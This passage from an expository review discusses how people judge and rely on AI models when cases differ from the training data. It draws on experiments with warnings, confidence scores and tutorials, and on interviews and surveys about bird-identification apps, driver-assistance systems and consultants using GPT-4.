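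For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimates. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those. They also tested how well various programs could distinguish the pairs that changed people's estimates from those that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program given only whether the answer to x′ was right scored 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which used the text of the questions, scored 0.81.

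So people partly agree on which questions go together, and their judgments depend on more than the questions' subject. The score of 0.81 would probably be lower for ordinary pairs. The researchers drew the test pairs from those that earlier versions of BERT rated as most or least likely to change people's beliefs, and these are easier to tell apart.

Of everything measured in these experiments, these changes in belief come closest to perceived similarity, but they also reflect other things. BERT predicted that people would change their estimates after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones, for the same pairs of questions. One pair had an easy question about colour and a hard one about chemistry. A right answer about colour was unlikely to change what people expected in chemistry, while a wrong one was more likely to. The two questions are equally similar whether the answer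 is right or wrong, so similarity cannot explain the difference.

A better test would have some people rate how alike the questions in each pair are, and others say whether they think a model would get one question right, before and after seeing its answer to the other. Researchers could then check whether people generalise more between questions that seem alike. They could also run real models on every pair to see whether success on one question predicts success on the other. The similarity ratings might predict people's beliefs very well but the models' answers badly.

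In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 70B, a 2023 language model, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Mistakes like this can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly, but the first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

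Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She correctly sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The second model gets some calculus right, so she concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It answers 200 correctly. Switching to the better model has lowered the accuracy she gets from 100 to 67 per cent.

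She also has twice as many right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful to her. If it does more harm, she would have been better off with the first model.

Vafa and colleagues describe this as a kind of distribution shift. Developers test a model on a fixed set of questions, but people use it on the questions they expect it to answer well, and they base those expectations on what they have already seen it do. The estate agent creates the shift when she reads a good explanation of a lease and then asks about roofs.

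The researchers looked for the effect in real models by using BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight language models and comparing those beliefs with the models' answers to 500 pairs of questions. For each pair, the score was b if the model answered x correctly and α(1 − b) if it did not, where b is the estimated belief and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1. A user with a given α should use the model only when her belief is above α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent if α is 1 and 99 per cent if α is 99.

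At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst (0.466). At 99 per cent, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca (0.379 against 0.392). The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on what people believe about questions the model gets wrong, so people's estimated confidence in wrong answers was only a point or two out of 100 higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. That small difference is based on 500 pairs and a program's guesses about people's beliefs. The calculus example proves that a better model can do worse in use, but these scores are weak evidence that this happened with GPT-4, and all eight models are now old.

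### What is easy for people

People misjudge where a model will work, perhaps partly because they judge a task's difficulty by their own experience. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this projection. In their account, people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans and from its successes on tasks that are hard for humans.

This way of reasoning works well for people. Suppose the chance of a right answer is

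1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and someone is either strong, with an ability of 2, or weak, with an ability of −2. On an easy question, with a difficulty of −2, a strong person fails 2 per cent of the time and a weak one 50 per cent. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the person is weak by about 28. On a hard question, with a difficulty of 2, the strong person fails 50 per cent of the time and the weak one 98 per cent, so a failure only doubles the odds.

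Now suppose that both questions have difficulty 0 for an AI. A failure on either should multiply the odds that the AI is weak by about 7. A user who assumes the AI finds the questions as hard as people do will multiply those odds by 28 when it fails the one people find easy, and may give up on a good model. She will also be far too impressed when it correctly answers the one people find hard.

Dreyfuss and Raux found in laboratory experiments that projection distorted people's expectations as predicted and could lead to poor decisions about whether to use an AI. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*, Raux described the pattern as overreaction to "both hard successes and easy mistakes".

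The researchers also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. If a parent asks how to get a baby to sleep through the night, answers about daytime naps and car seats are both useless, but the first is a more reasonable misunderstanding. In a plan registered as *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, the researchers predicted that people would be less willing to use the chatbot after a less reasonable misunderstanding. They measured whether participants then chose the chatbot or a set of articles, what share of questions participants expected the chatbot to answer well, and how much they trusted it.

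The results supported the prediction. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), among equally uninformative answers, those less similar to what a person would expect significantly reduced trust and engagement. In this experiment, people's beliefs about a model depended on how similar its answer was to the one they expected. The experiment did not test the effect of similarity between questions.

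Projection matters more when questions that are easy for people are not easy for models. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected such cases in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, it was easy for people without special knowledge, and a failure on it looked absurd for such a capable model.

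The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four unrelated questions right in a row only 89 per cent of the time. Still, a user who sees a model count the mugs in one picture correctly cannot be sure that it will do so in the next, even if the pictures look alike to her.

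These rates do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for questions that had already caused a failure. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also tests models, with 2,876 questions about images. It argues that such tests should establish what people can solve separately from how models perform, and it too found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception.

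Users who assume that the best models will answer an easy question correctly are usually right, but they may draw the wrong conclusion from a rare failure. If a model miscounts the windows in a photograph of a house, projection would lead a user to distrust its explanation of a lease, even though that explanation may be excellent. Neither test can show how often this happens, because their designers recorded the models' answers but not what users expected before or after seeing them.

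## Experiments that tell people about the shift

When people follow a model too closely on unfamiliar cases, researchers can tell them which cases are unfamiliar and see what changes. The three estate agents each missed a different step, so this information would affect them differently. A note beside each converted warehouse saying "The training data contain very few houses like this" would help the agent who overlooked the warehouses in her spreadsheet. Such a note would do less for the agent who knew the mansions were unusual but assumed a computer could price them. It would probably do nothing for the agent who expected a bad estimate and entered it anyway because the form was due.

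### From the effect of a warning to the step that failed

Suppose half of a group of agents notice that the mansions are unlike earlier houses. Of those who notice, 60 per cent expect larger errors, and of those who expect larger errors, 80 per cent rely on the program less. Without a message about the houses, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent of the group, rely on it less. If everyone reads a message that the houses are unfamiliar, the share rises to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. If the message adds that the program is usually wrong about such houses, everyone expects larger errors, but 20 per cent still don't rely on it less, so the share rises only to 80 per cent.

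An experiment with these three groups could therefore give only a rough estimate of how much each step contributes. The calculation assumes that agents who have to be told about the mansions are as likely to draw the right conclusion as agents who notice them on their own, but those who have to be told may well be less likely to.

A warning can also work as an instruction to change the estimate. An agent may reason that nobody would label a house as unfamiliar unless the estimate was bad, and change it without thinking about the training data. Another agent, who had already noticed the shift and expected errors, might overrule the program only after the warning because somebody seems to want her to. The warning got her to act on what she already believed, but the researchers would probably conclude that it helped her notice the shift or infer that errors were likely.

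A warning that changes nothing is even harder to interpret. The agents may not have read it or believed it. They may also have already noticed the shift and reasonably decided that their own guesses would be worse than the program's. The result suggests a failure to act only if the agents say that they expect large errors and could have given better answers themselves.

### One correction for every case

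In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people correct a model's predictions when some cases resemble its training data (inliers) and others don't (outliers). A February 2024 version listed in Harvard Business School's *Publications* adds that outliers often come from covariate shift. People should usually correct the model more on outliers. The researchers predicted that people would instead correct both kinds of case by about the same amount, which they call naïve adjusting.

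In the first online experiment, some participants saw only inliers, some saw only outliers and some saw both. Those who saw both were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible predictions than those who saw only one kind.

To see how mixing the cases could do this, suppose the program's estimates are too low by $5,000 for ordinary houses and by $40,000 for unusual ones. An agent who handles only one kind of house can learn to add roughly the right amount. An agent who handles equal numbers of both might add the average, $22,500, to every estimate. She would then be $17,500 too high on each ordinary house and $17,500 too low on each unusual one. If agents who handle only one kind are typically off by $7,000, since nobody learns the correction perfectly, her error is 150 per cent larger.

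She may never find this out from her monthly total, because the errors cancel out and the total is about right even though every valuation is wrong.

Participants who saw mixed cases had trouble treating outliers and ordinary cases differently. They were not simply unable to correct for an outlier, since people who saw only outliers came much closer to the best predictions. The participants with mixed cases may not have recognised the outliers, or they may have recognised them and stuck to one habitual correction because it was less work.

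### Labels on familiar and unfamiliar cases

In the second experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues added a warning when a case's features made it an outlier, an endorsement when they made it an inlier, or both. The warning reduced participants' distance from the best predictions by an average of 35 per cent, the endorsement by 28 per cent, and the two together by 49 per cent. The table applies these percentages to the agent who adds 22.5 to everything, assuming that she improves equally on both kinds of house.

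| Labels | Distance from the ideal | Added to ordinary houses | Added to unusual houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Endorsements | 12.6 | 17.6 | 27.4 |
| Warnings | 11.4 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| Both | 8.9 | 13.9 | 31.1 |
| (Ideal) | 0 | 5 | 40 |

With both labels, her two corrections differ by about 17, half the ideal difference of 35. The labels leave her little to notice for herself, so the shortfall probably comes from a later step. She may know that a house is an outlier but not that it needs eight times the usual correction.

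The results are hard to explain as a general loss of trust in the model. Suppose the warnings had only made the agent more suspicious, so that she added 32.5 to every estimate. She would be 27.5 off on ordinary houses and 7.5 off on unusual ones, and her average error would still be 17.5. Any single correction between 5 and 40 gives the same average, so to get closer she has to correct the two kinds of house by different amounts.

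A participant could adjust her estimate by obeying the label, without looking at the house. Endorsements encourage people to follow the model, so obeying an instruction to distrust it is less likely to explain the whole result. A direct test would attach warnings to some ordinary cases at random. If participants changed those estimates as much as their estimates for real outliers, they would be reacting only to the label.

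The third experiment included "fringeliers", the researchers' term for cases with features only just outside the range of the training data. Such cases could make warnings harmful. If the largest house in the old records is 400 square metres, a warning based on that range will appear at 401, where the program is hardly worse than at 399. Suppose a house of 401 square metres needs a correction of 8. An agent who sees the warning and adds 28.6 is off by 20.6, while adding her usual 22.5 would have left her off by only 14.5. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that both labels remained useful when fringeliers were present.

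Warnings based on the range of each feature would still miss the converted warehouses, where only the combination of features is unusual.

### A familiarity score for each input

The participants in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* saw a number instead of a label. The score ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers scaled it so that about 95 per cent of inputs like the training data would get 90 or more. They recruited 192 people from Mechanical Turk, not clinicians, because they were interested in health apps for consumers. (The paper's counts of men and women add up to 222.)

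Each participant judged 24 simulated results from models for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. They could look at the photograph, play the recording or see a chart of the movement. Half the results came with the score, and the screen always gave the model's accuracy as 90 per cent. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

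Trust rose with high scores and fell with low ones. The table shows how strongly the score affected each rating. The researchers call 0.32 a medium effect and 0.48 a large one.

| Input | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to make a medical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Sound | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Motion | 0.36 | 0.13 |

People changed their trust about twice as much as their decisions. The smaller change in decisions may have been reasonable, since someone who distrusts a positive result for skin cancer can still sensibly decide to see a doctor. The participants also knew that the data were not their own and that nothing depended on their answers.

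For each type of input, participants picked the high-scoring inputs from only five new examples, so lucky guesses could account for much of their overlap with the correct picks (0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound and 0.64 for motion). If three of the five examples have high scores and a person picks three at random, the average overlap is 0.46. If two have high scores and the person picks two, it is 0.30. Participants therefore did better than chance, but perhaps not by much for motion data. They may also have known beforehand that a blurred photograph is a poor input for a medical model.

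The researchers point out that participants' trust may also have depended on how they judged the inputs themselves, and they suggest assigning the scores at random. That would show whether people believe a low score even when the photograph looks normal.

### Unmarked cases

Warning people about some cases also changes how they treat the rest. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes three experiments in which people learned how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. When the descriptions identified groups on which the system did badly, people tended to rely on it more for cases without a description. This is sensible if the warnings cover most of the system's weak spots. Otherwise, people may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the system is reliable when it isn't.

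Suppose people follow the program on 70 per cent of the houses it gets wrong. With warnings in place, they follow it on 40 per cent of such houses when there is a warning and on 80 per cent when there isn't. If a share s of the wrong estimates carry warnings, people now follow

40s + 80(1 − s) = 80 − 40s

per cent of the wrong estimates. This is below 70 only if s is more than a quarter. A system that flags fewer of the errors than that does more harm than good, at least as far as over-reliance is concerned.

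The detectors behind the health score did not always reach that level. The skin model was right on 92 per cent of familiar images and 74 per cent of images from a related collection. One detector, set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, flagged only about 10 per cent of those from the related collection. For lung sounds recorded with another stethoscope, the model's accuracy fell from 79 to 2 per cent, and the same detector flagged 46 per cent of the recordings. More than half of the recordings would therefore have received a high score. High scores affected participants' trust more than low ones did, so a mistaken high score could lead people to trust wrong predictions.

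The same detector flagged every photo in a set of ordinary face photos, all of which the skin model had classified as vascular lesions. But almost anyone could tell without a score that a portrait doesn't belong in a skin cancer test. The detector was least useful for subtle differences, which laypeople are also likely to miss.

### When the warning is hard to miss

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, a 2025 paper from a conference in Hawaii, Harris, Capiola and colleagues made noticing and inferring about as easy as they can be. Their 130 participants from Mechanical Turk checked a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each screen showed 15 pictures for 18 seconds. The model mislabeled five of them, and a yellow border marked each of these as a low-confidence answer. Participants started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents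 for every picture that still had the wrong label at the end.

For one group, all five errors were on pictures of other small mammals, such as squirrels, which the researchers had told participants the model could not classify. For the other group, all the errors were on pictures of cats and dogs.

| | Errors on untrained animals | Errors on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
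| Average time to correct an error | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Understanding of how the model works (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |
| Willingness to rely on the model (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 3.51 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in willingness to rely on the model. People who saw the squirrels felt that they understood the model better, and several explained in their comments that it could recognize only cats and dogs. People who saw misclassified cats and dogs had to guess at reasons, such as poor lighting or an unusual breed.

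Yet those who saw the squirrels left 15 per cent of the errors uncorrected, against 9 per cent in the other group. They could see that a squirrel was not a cat, they knew that the model had no label for it, and a yellow border drew attention to it. Most of the uncorrected errors must therefore have come from a failure to act, perhaps because participants had only 18 seconds for 15 pictures. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants became complacent because the model flagged every strange picture, but warn that the difference was small and could be due to chance.

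Both groups had yellow borders, so the experiment cannot show how much the borders helped. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* offers a closer comparison. Its 130 participants sorted images with either a model that was always highly confident or one whose confidence better matched its accuracy. They performed better with the second model and became more willing to rely on it over time.

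People can use a model's confidence when it is informative, though a model can also be confident about unfamiliar cases. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids for high-stakes decisions. When people saw the AI's confidence levels, they followed it more closely when it was right and less when it was wrong. When they saw detailed reasoning, their reliance stayed about the same, although they found the reasoning helpful.

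Knowing that a case is risky doesn't tell people the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's leading answers did much better than unaided people on the questions it got right, but no better on those it got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The study didn't test warnings, but it shows that handing the model's least certain cases to people offers little protection if they see its answers first and can't do much better than the model on their own.

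### What people believe about themselves

A warning changes what people believe about the model, but how much they rely on it also depends on what they believe about their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. People also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

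Suppose an agent's own estimates are typically off by $60,000, but she thinks they are off by only $30,000. The program's estimates are off by $30,000. Under the earlier formula for combining two independent estimates, she should give the program a weight of 0.80, but her mistaken belief about her own error leads her to give it 0.50. She then receives a correct warning that the program's error on the new houses has risen to $60,000. She lowers its weight to 0.20, when the right weight is 0.50.

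The weight she gives the program falls by 0.30, exactly as much as it should. Researchers who measured only this change would conclude that the warning had worked perfectly, even though she still relies on the program too little, as she did before.

### Information about the whole batch

A company may not be able to mark individual cases, and may only be able to tell users how accurate the model is overall. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this with information about each case. Their 272 participants, from Prolific, judged whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right about 32 of the 40. One group worked without it, and the other four saw its predictions with different information:

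- nothing else
- its overall accuracy of 80 per cent
- its confidence in each prediction
- its accuracy for similar people, along with its overall accuracy

To find the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict where the main model would be wrong, and used it to sort people into groups. This second model was only 66 per cent accurate. They also chose the eight wrong predictions so that the confidence and accuracy figures were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four.

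People who saw any information about the model's performance made better decisions than people who saw none. Those who saw its confidence, or its accuracy for similar people, were better at telling when to follow it, and the accuracy figures seemed to help slightly more. All the cases came from the same data set as the training data, so this is evidence about how people use such figures, not about distribution shift. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which users of a real model often don't.

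Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for information about each case when a batch is mixed. At the agency where four fifths of the houses were now luxury houses, the program's accuracy had fallen to 42 per cent. An agent who learned this would have good reason to distrust the program on most of her houses, but she might also ignore it on family houses, where it was still right 92 per cent of the time. If all the new houses were luxury houses, one message about the batch would be as useful as a warning on each house. DiSorbo and colleagues' participants had much less trouble when all their cases were the same kind.

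A message about a batch can also encourage people to look for a change themselves, as the warning did for some of Forsgren and colleagues' participants. The participants still had to work out from the rings when the proportion changed and in which direction.

### Lessons about a model's mistakes

Researchers can try to teach people how a model fails instead of warning them about particular cases. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this approach with hotel reviews. The 234 participants judged whether each review came from a real guest or from someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They first answered alone, then saw the model's advice with the ten most influential words highlighted, and gave a final answer.

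Some participants also practiced on eight reviews. They decided whether the model's advice was correct, adjusted highlights that seemed wrong, and then learned what they had missed. He and colleagues expected this practice to teach people when to trust the advice, but people relied on the model less and did not get better at judging when it was right. The researchers think that seeing the model's weaknesses early may have led people to underestimate it, and that some participants overestimated their own ability.

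The choice of practice reviews may have contributed. The model was wrong on half of them, because the researchers wanted a balance of good and bad advice. Someone who began by believing the model was right 70 per cent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten earlier cases, should lower her estimate to 11/18, or 61 per cent, after seeing it get four of eight reviews right. If those eight reviews were not a typical sample, updating correctly on them would make her estimate less accurate.

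DiSorbo and colleagues' results mostly rule out this general distrust for their own labels. A drop in reliance doesn't show that people had previously failed to notice or infer anything. In the study by He and colleagues, the reviews came from the model's own data set, so participants had no shift to notice. They could learn that the model made mistakes, but had to work out for themselves which new reviews it would get wrong.

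Chiang and Yin tested tutorials with laypeople in 2022, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. Some participants had no tutorial. The others had tutorials that differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning generally or the model participants were about to use. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites this experiment as evidence that AI literacy affects trust and reliance.

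After an interactive tutorial about the particular model, participants who were already fairly good at the task relied on the model less in cases where they could do better themselves. No tutorial changed how much weaker participants relied on the model.

The weaker participants may have understood the tutorial and acted on it, since the model may still have been better than they were. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* found a similar limit. The benefit of its descriptions depended on how obvious the AI's failures were and whether people could correct them. A real estate agent who has never sold a mansion can't do much with the knowledge that a model's estimate for one is wrong.

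People may find facts about a model easier to use when those facts apply to specific cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, while knowing things the algorithm did not. They tended to weight its predictions too similarly across products, which increased their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. Telling them which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced their errors by 25 per cent. Another experiment steered people away from weighting the algorithm's advice and towards adjusting its predictions only for what they alone knew, which reduced errors by 34 per cent.

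An estate agent could use the same kind of information. If she knows that the program receives the floor area and the number of bedrooms but not the condition of the roof, she can work out which estimates to lower without a label on any of them. This corrects for a missing feature rather than a distribution shift. To correct the estimates for mansions, she would need to know what kinds of houses were in the training data.

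### General notices on language models

For language models, researchers have tested notices that apply to every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors. In one, Kıyak and colleagues gave some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, gave others no notice, and measured how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Because the notice applies equally to every diagnosis, it can make students more cautious overall but doesn't help them choose which diagnosis to doubt.

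The review also includes an experiment closer to a warning about a single case. Kaate and colleagues used an AI-generated profile of a typical customer, which product designers could question. When asked a question it had no data to answer, the profile gave an invented reply. A mention of the missing data served as the cue to the problem, and the researchers measured whether people used the reply anyway.

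The review classes both experiments as studies of reliance, not of scepticism or of whether people checked the answer. A student who never doubted a diagnosis would therefore count the same as one who doubted it but had no better alternative.

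## Interviews, surveys and records from systems in use

In the experiments, researchers chose the cases and could check every answer. In everyday use, nobody tells people when the cases change, results arrive late or never, and people may use the same model for months. Researchers can seldom control these conditions, so they have asked users how they judge a model, tested what users know about its limits, and examined models that failed.

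### Birdwatchers and an identification app

Merlin is a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 of its regular users for about an hour each in July and August 2022. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, and five used or studied it daily. Their knowledge of birds ranged from none to professional.

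Most participants thought that Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten, but many did not accept every answer. They were more likely to believe it if the species was common in the area and doubted it if the species was very rare. They were also more sceptical about birds that experts find hard to tell apart, such as small brown birds. Some checked its answers by comparing their photograph with the app's reference pictures, looking for a bird they had only heard, or asking other birdwatchers.

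Doubting rare birds is sensible even when nothing has shifted. Suppose a common species outnumbers a rare lookalike by 99 to 1 in some wood, and the app mistakes each for the other 5 per cent of the time. When it names the rare species, the chance that it is right is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05)

or about 16 per cent. A user who doubts the answer is usually correct, though she has noticed nothing about the training data and the app is working as well as ever. (If the app has already used her location to rule out unlikely species, she may be counting the rarity twice.) Her rule also depends on knowing the local birds. On holiday in another country, where the app might well be less accurate, she may have no idea which species are rare.

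Kim and colleagues came closest to asking about a distribution shift when they described a sick bird that a vet could not identify and asked whether participants would recommend the Merlin app. One of the five participants with a strong AI background called sick birds "out-of-distribution" and explained, "I assume Merlin is not trained on sick birds". Another participant also doubted that the app would work, but because sick birds are often young, and young birds are harder for everybody to identify and "presumably harder for Merlin".

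The second participant judged what would be hard for the app by what is hard for people, which Dreyfuss and Raux call projection. Here both ways of reasoning led to the same doubt, but they would lead to different conclusions about a bird that is easy for people to recognise and rare in the training photographs. Kim and colleagues point out that image classifiers often make different mistakes from people, although they could not rule out that Merlin has trouble with the same birds as people.

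The birdwatchers said they relied on the app less for difficult birds, which conflicts with some of the experiments. Chiang and Yin's participants relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases, and people may generally rely more on AI when a task is hard. One possible reason for the difference is that birdwatchers can leave a bird unidentified, as some did when they could not confirm the app's answer, whereas participants in an experiment have to answer. The birdwatchers were also describing their own habits, and they may have remembered being more careful than they were.

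Participants who knew little about birds could not use most of these checks. One said of the app, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", and added that they would not know if it was making mistakes. This fits the experiments in which a model's errors helped only people who could recognise them.

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a companion paper from the same interviews, reports that five of the 20 users had tested the app's limits themselves. Some played it the sounds of other animals or imitated birds. Others shortened a recording or removed the location to see whether the answer changed. These users were creating small shifts, and because they knew the right answer, they could tell when the app was wrong. However, an app that correctly ignores a barking dog may still misidentify a young bird's call. Eight participants wanted the app to show how confident it was.

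The interviews show which cues people use, but not how well the cues work, because nobody checked whether the identifications that users doubted were wrong. The interviewers asked "Do you know when Merlin works well and not?" and suggested that it might do better on certain inputs or species. Some participants may not have thought about this until they were asked. All the participants were active users, so the interviews leave out people who deleted the app after noticing too many mistakes.

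### Drivers and the conditions their cars were designed for

Drivers who use assistance systems face a similar problem. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, and lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Manufacturers design these systems for particular roads, speeds and weather, and engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

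The conditions a system is designed for only approximate its training data. A manufacturer might restrict lane centring to motorways for legal reasons even though it trained the software on plenty of city streets. A motorway in clear weather may be within the designed conditions and still contain a trailer unlike anything in the training data. Parts of a system may not use machine learning. A driver who knows the conditions has a useful guide to where the system is likely to fail, but she may not know what its training data looked like.

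Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 American drivers recruited through Prolific in August and September 2025. All had recently driven a car with at least one advanced driver assistance system. They judged 28 statements true or false, 16 about adaptive cruise control and 12 about lane centring. For example, the cruise control statement "Provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent" is false, and the lane centring statement "Functionality may be affected by sun glare" is true.

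The table shows results for the 2,267 drivers who had bought their main car within five years. The last three rows cover only those whose car had adaptive cruise control.

| | Bought new | Bought used |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about cruise control | 65% | 65% |
| Correct answers about lane centring | 67% | 67% |
| Unsure whether their cruise control works in stop-and-go traffic | 31% | 31% |
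| Seller explained its operating conditions | 15% | 9% |
| Seller explained when it might not work as expected | 12% | 6% |

Someone who guessed every answer would get about half right. If drivers knew some answers and guessed the rest, an average of 65 to 67 per cent means they knew only about a third. The average covers what the systems do as well as where they work, so it only partly measures whether drivers know the conditions the systems were designed for. The question about stop-and-go traffic, which many drivers meet every week, is more direct, and nearly a third of owners didn't know whether their own car's system could handle it.

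Owning a car for longer does not seem to solve the problem. More buyers of new cars than of used ones gave themselves the highest rating for understanding cruise control (44 per cent against 38), but the two groups' scores were the same. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* similarly found that confident drivers were more likely to own a car with these systems, but that owners did not seem to understand them better. Owners have few chances to learn where a system fails if it works well on most journeys. In the 2025 survey, only about one buyer in seven reported that adaptive cruise control had ever behaved unexpectedly.

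Some drivers greatly overestimate what partially automated driving systems can do. According to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, a 2022 report from the American road safety institute IIHS, 53 per cent of users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The figures were 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of these systems could drive the car without supervision. CBS News reports that the sample was about 600 regular users and that, according to the lead author, many had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected. The large differences between brands suggest that a system's design and marketing partly shape people's expectations, as the institute's president proposed.

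A driver who correctly answers that sun glare can affect lane centring may not think of it when the sun comes out. Mason and colleagues did not observe anyone driving. They cite a 2021 simulator study in which drivers with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control reacted faster in several situations where it failed to respond. This suggests that the knowledge helps, but it does not show how often people use it on real roads.

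A video would be a better test than a written statement because drivers would have to spot the relevant condition as well as remember that it matters. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey about steering, in which researchers showed owners a clip of a driver making a gentle manoeuvre to test whether the owners understood how their own system would respond. Researchers could show drivers similar clips of wet roads, faded lane markings and low sun, mixed with clips of ordinary conditions, and ask whether they would expect the system to cope.

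### Consultants and a task beyond the model

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether professionals judge a model's limits better in their own field, using 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The model was the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind today's models.

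The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a business case with a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders, and asked them to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested and adjusted the case until GPT-4 tended to get it wrong when given only the instructions and the files.

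| | Right answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts | 60% | 26 minutes |

Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without it. The introduction may have worsened performance further, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Such an effect would fit the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, in which information about a model led people to follow its recommendations more often, whether they were right or wrong.

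If GPT-4 always gave the wrong answer, and the consultants who ignored it did as well as those without it, the share s who followed it would satisfy

84.5 × (1 − s) = 70.6

so s would be about 16 per cent. For the group that had the introduction, it would be 29 per cent. On these assumptions, most consultants did not give in to the model, but enough did to do real damage. Their colleagues might not have caught the mistakes either. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

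This case does not involve a distribution shift in the sense used here. GPT-4's training text probably contained many business cases, and a model can fail on a familiar kind of problem because it is hard. It can also succeed on one unlike anything in its training data. Nor did these consultants see the model do well on earlier cases before its accuracy fell. They had worked on a similar case first, but without AI. (The other 385 consultants worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. The 255 of them who used it did better work in less time than the 130 who did not.)

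Like users who face a shift, the consultants had a model that was less accurate than it appeared, and nothing on the screen indicated this. The experiment shows that expertise in the subject does not reliably protect people in this situation. It can't show whether experts would notice a change in the cases, because the cases did not change.

### Nurses and a sepsis alert

The consultants had one case and no feedback. Hospital staff may see the same model's output many times a day, which gives them a better chance to notice when something changes.

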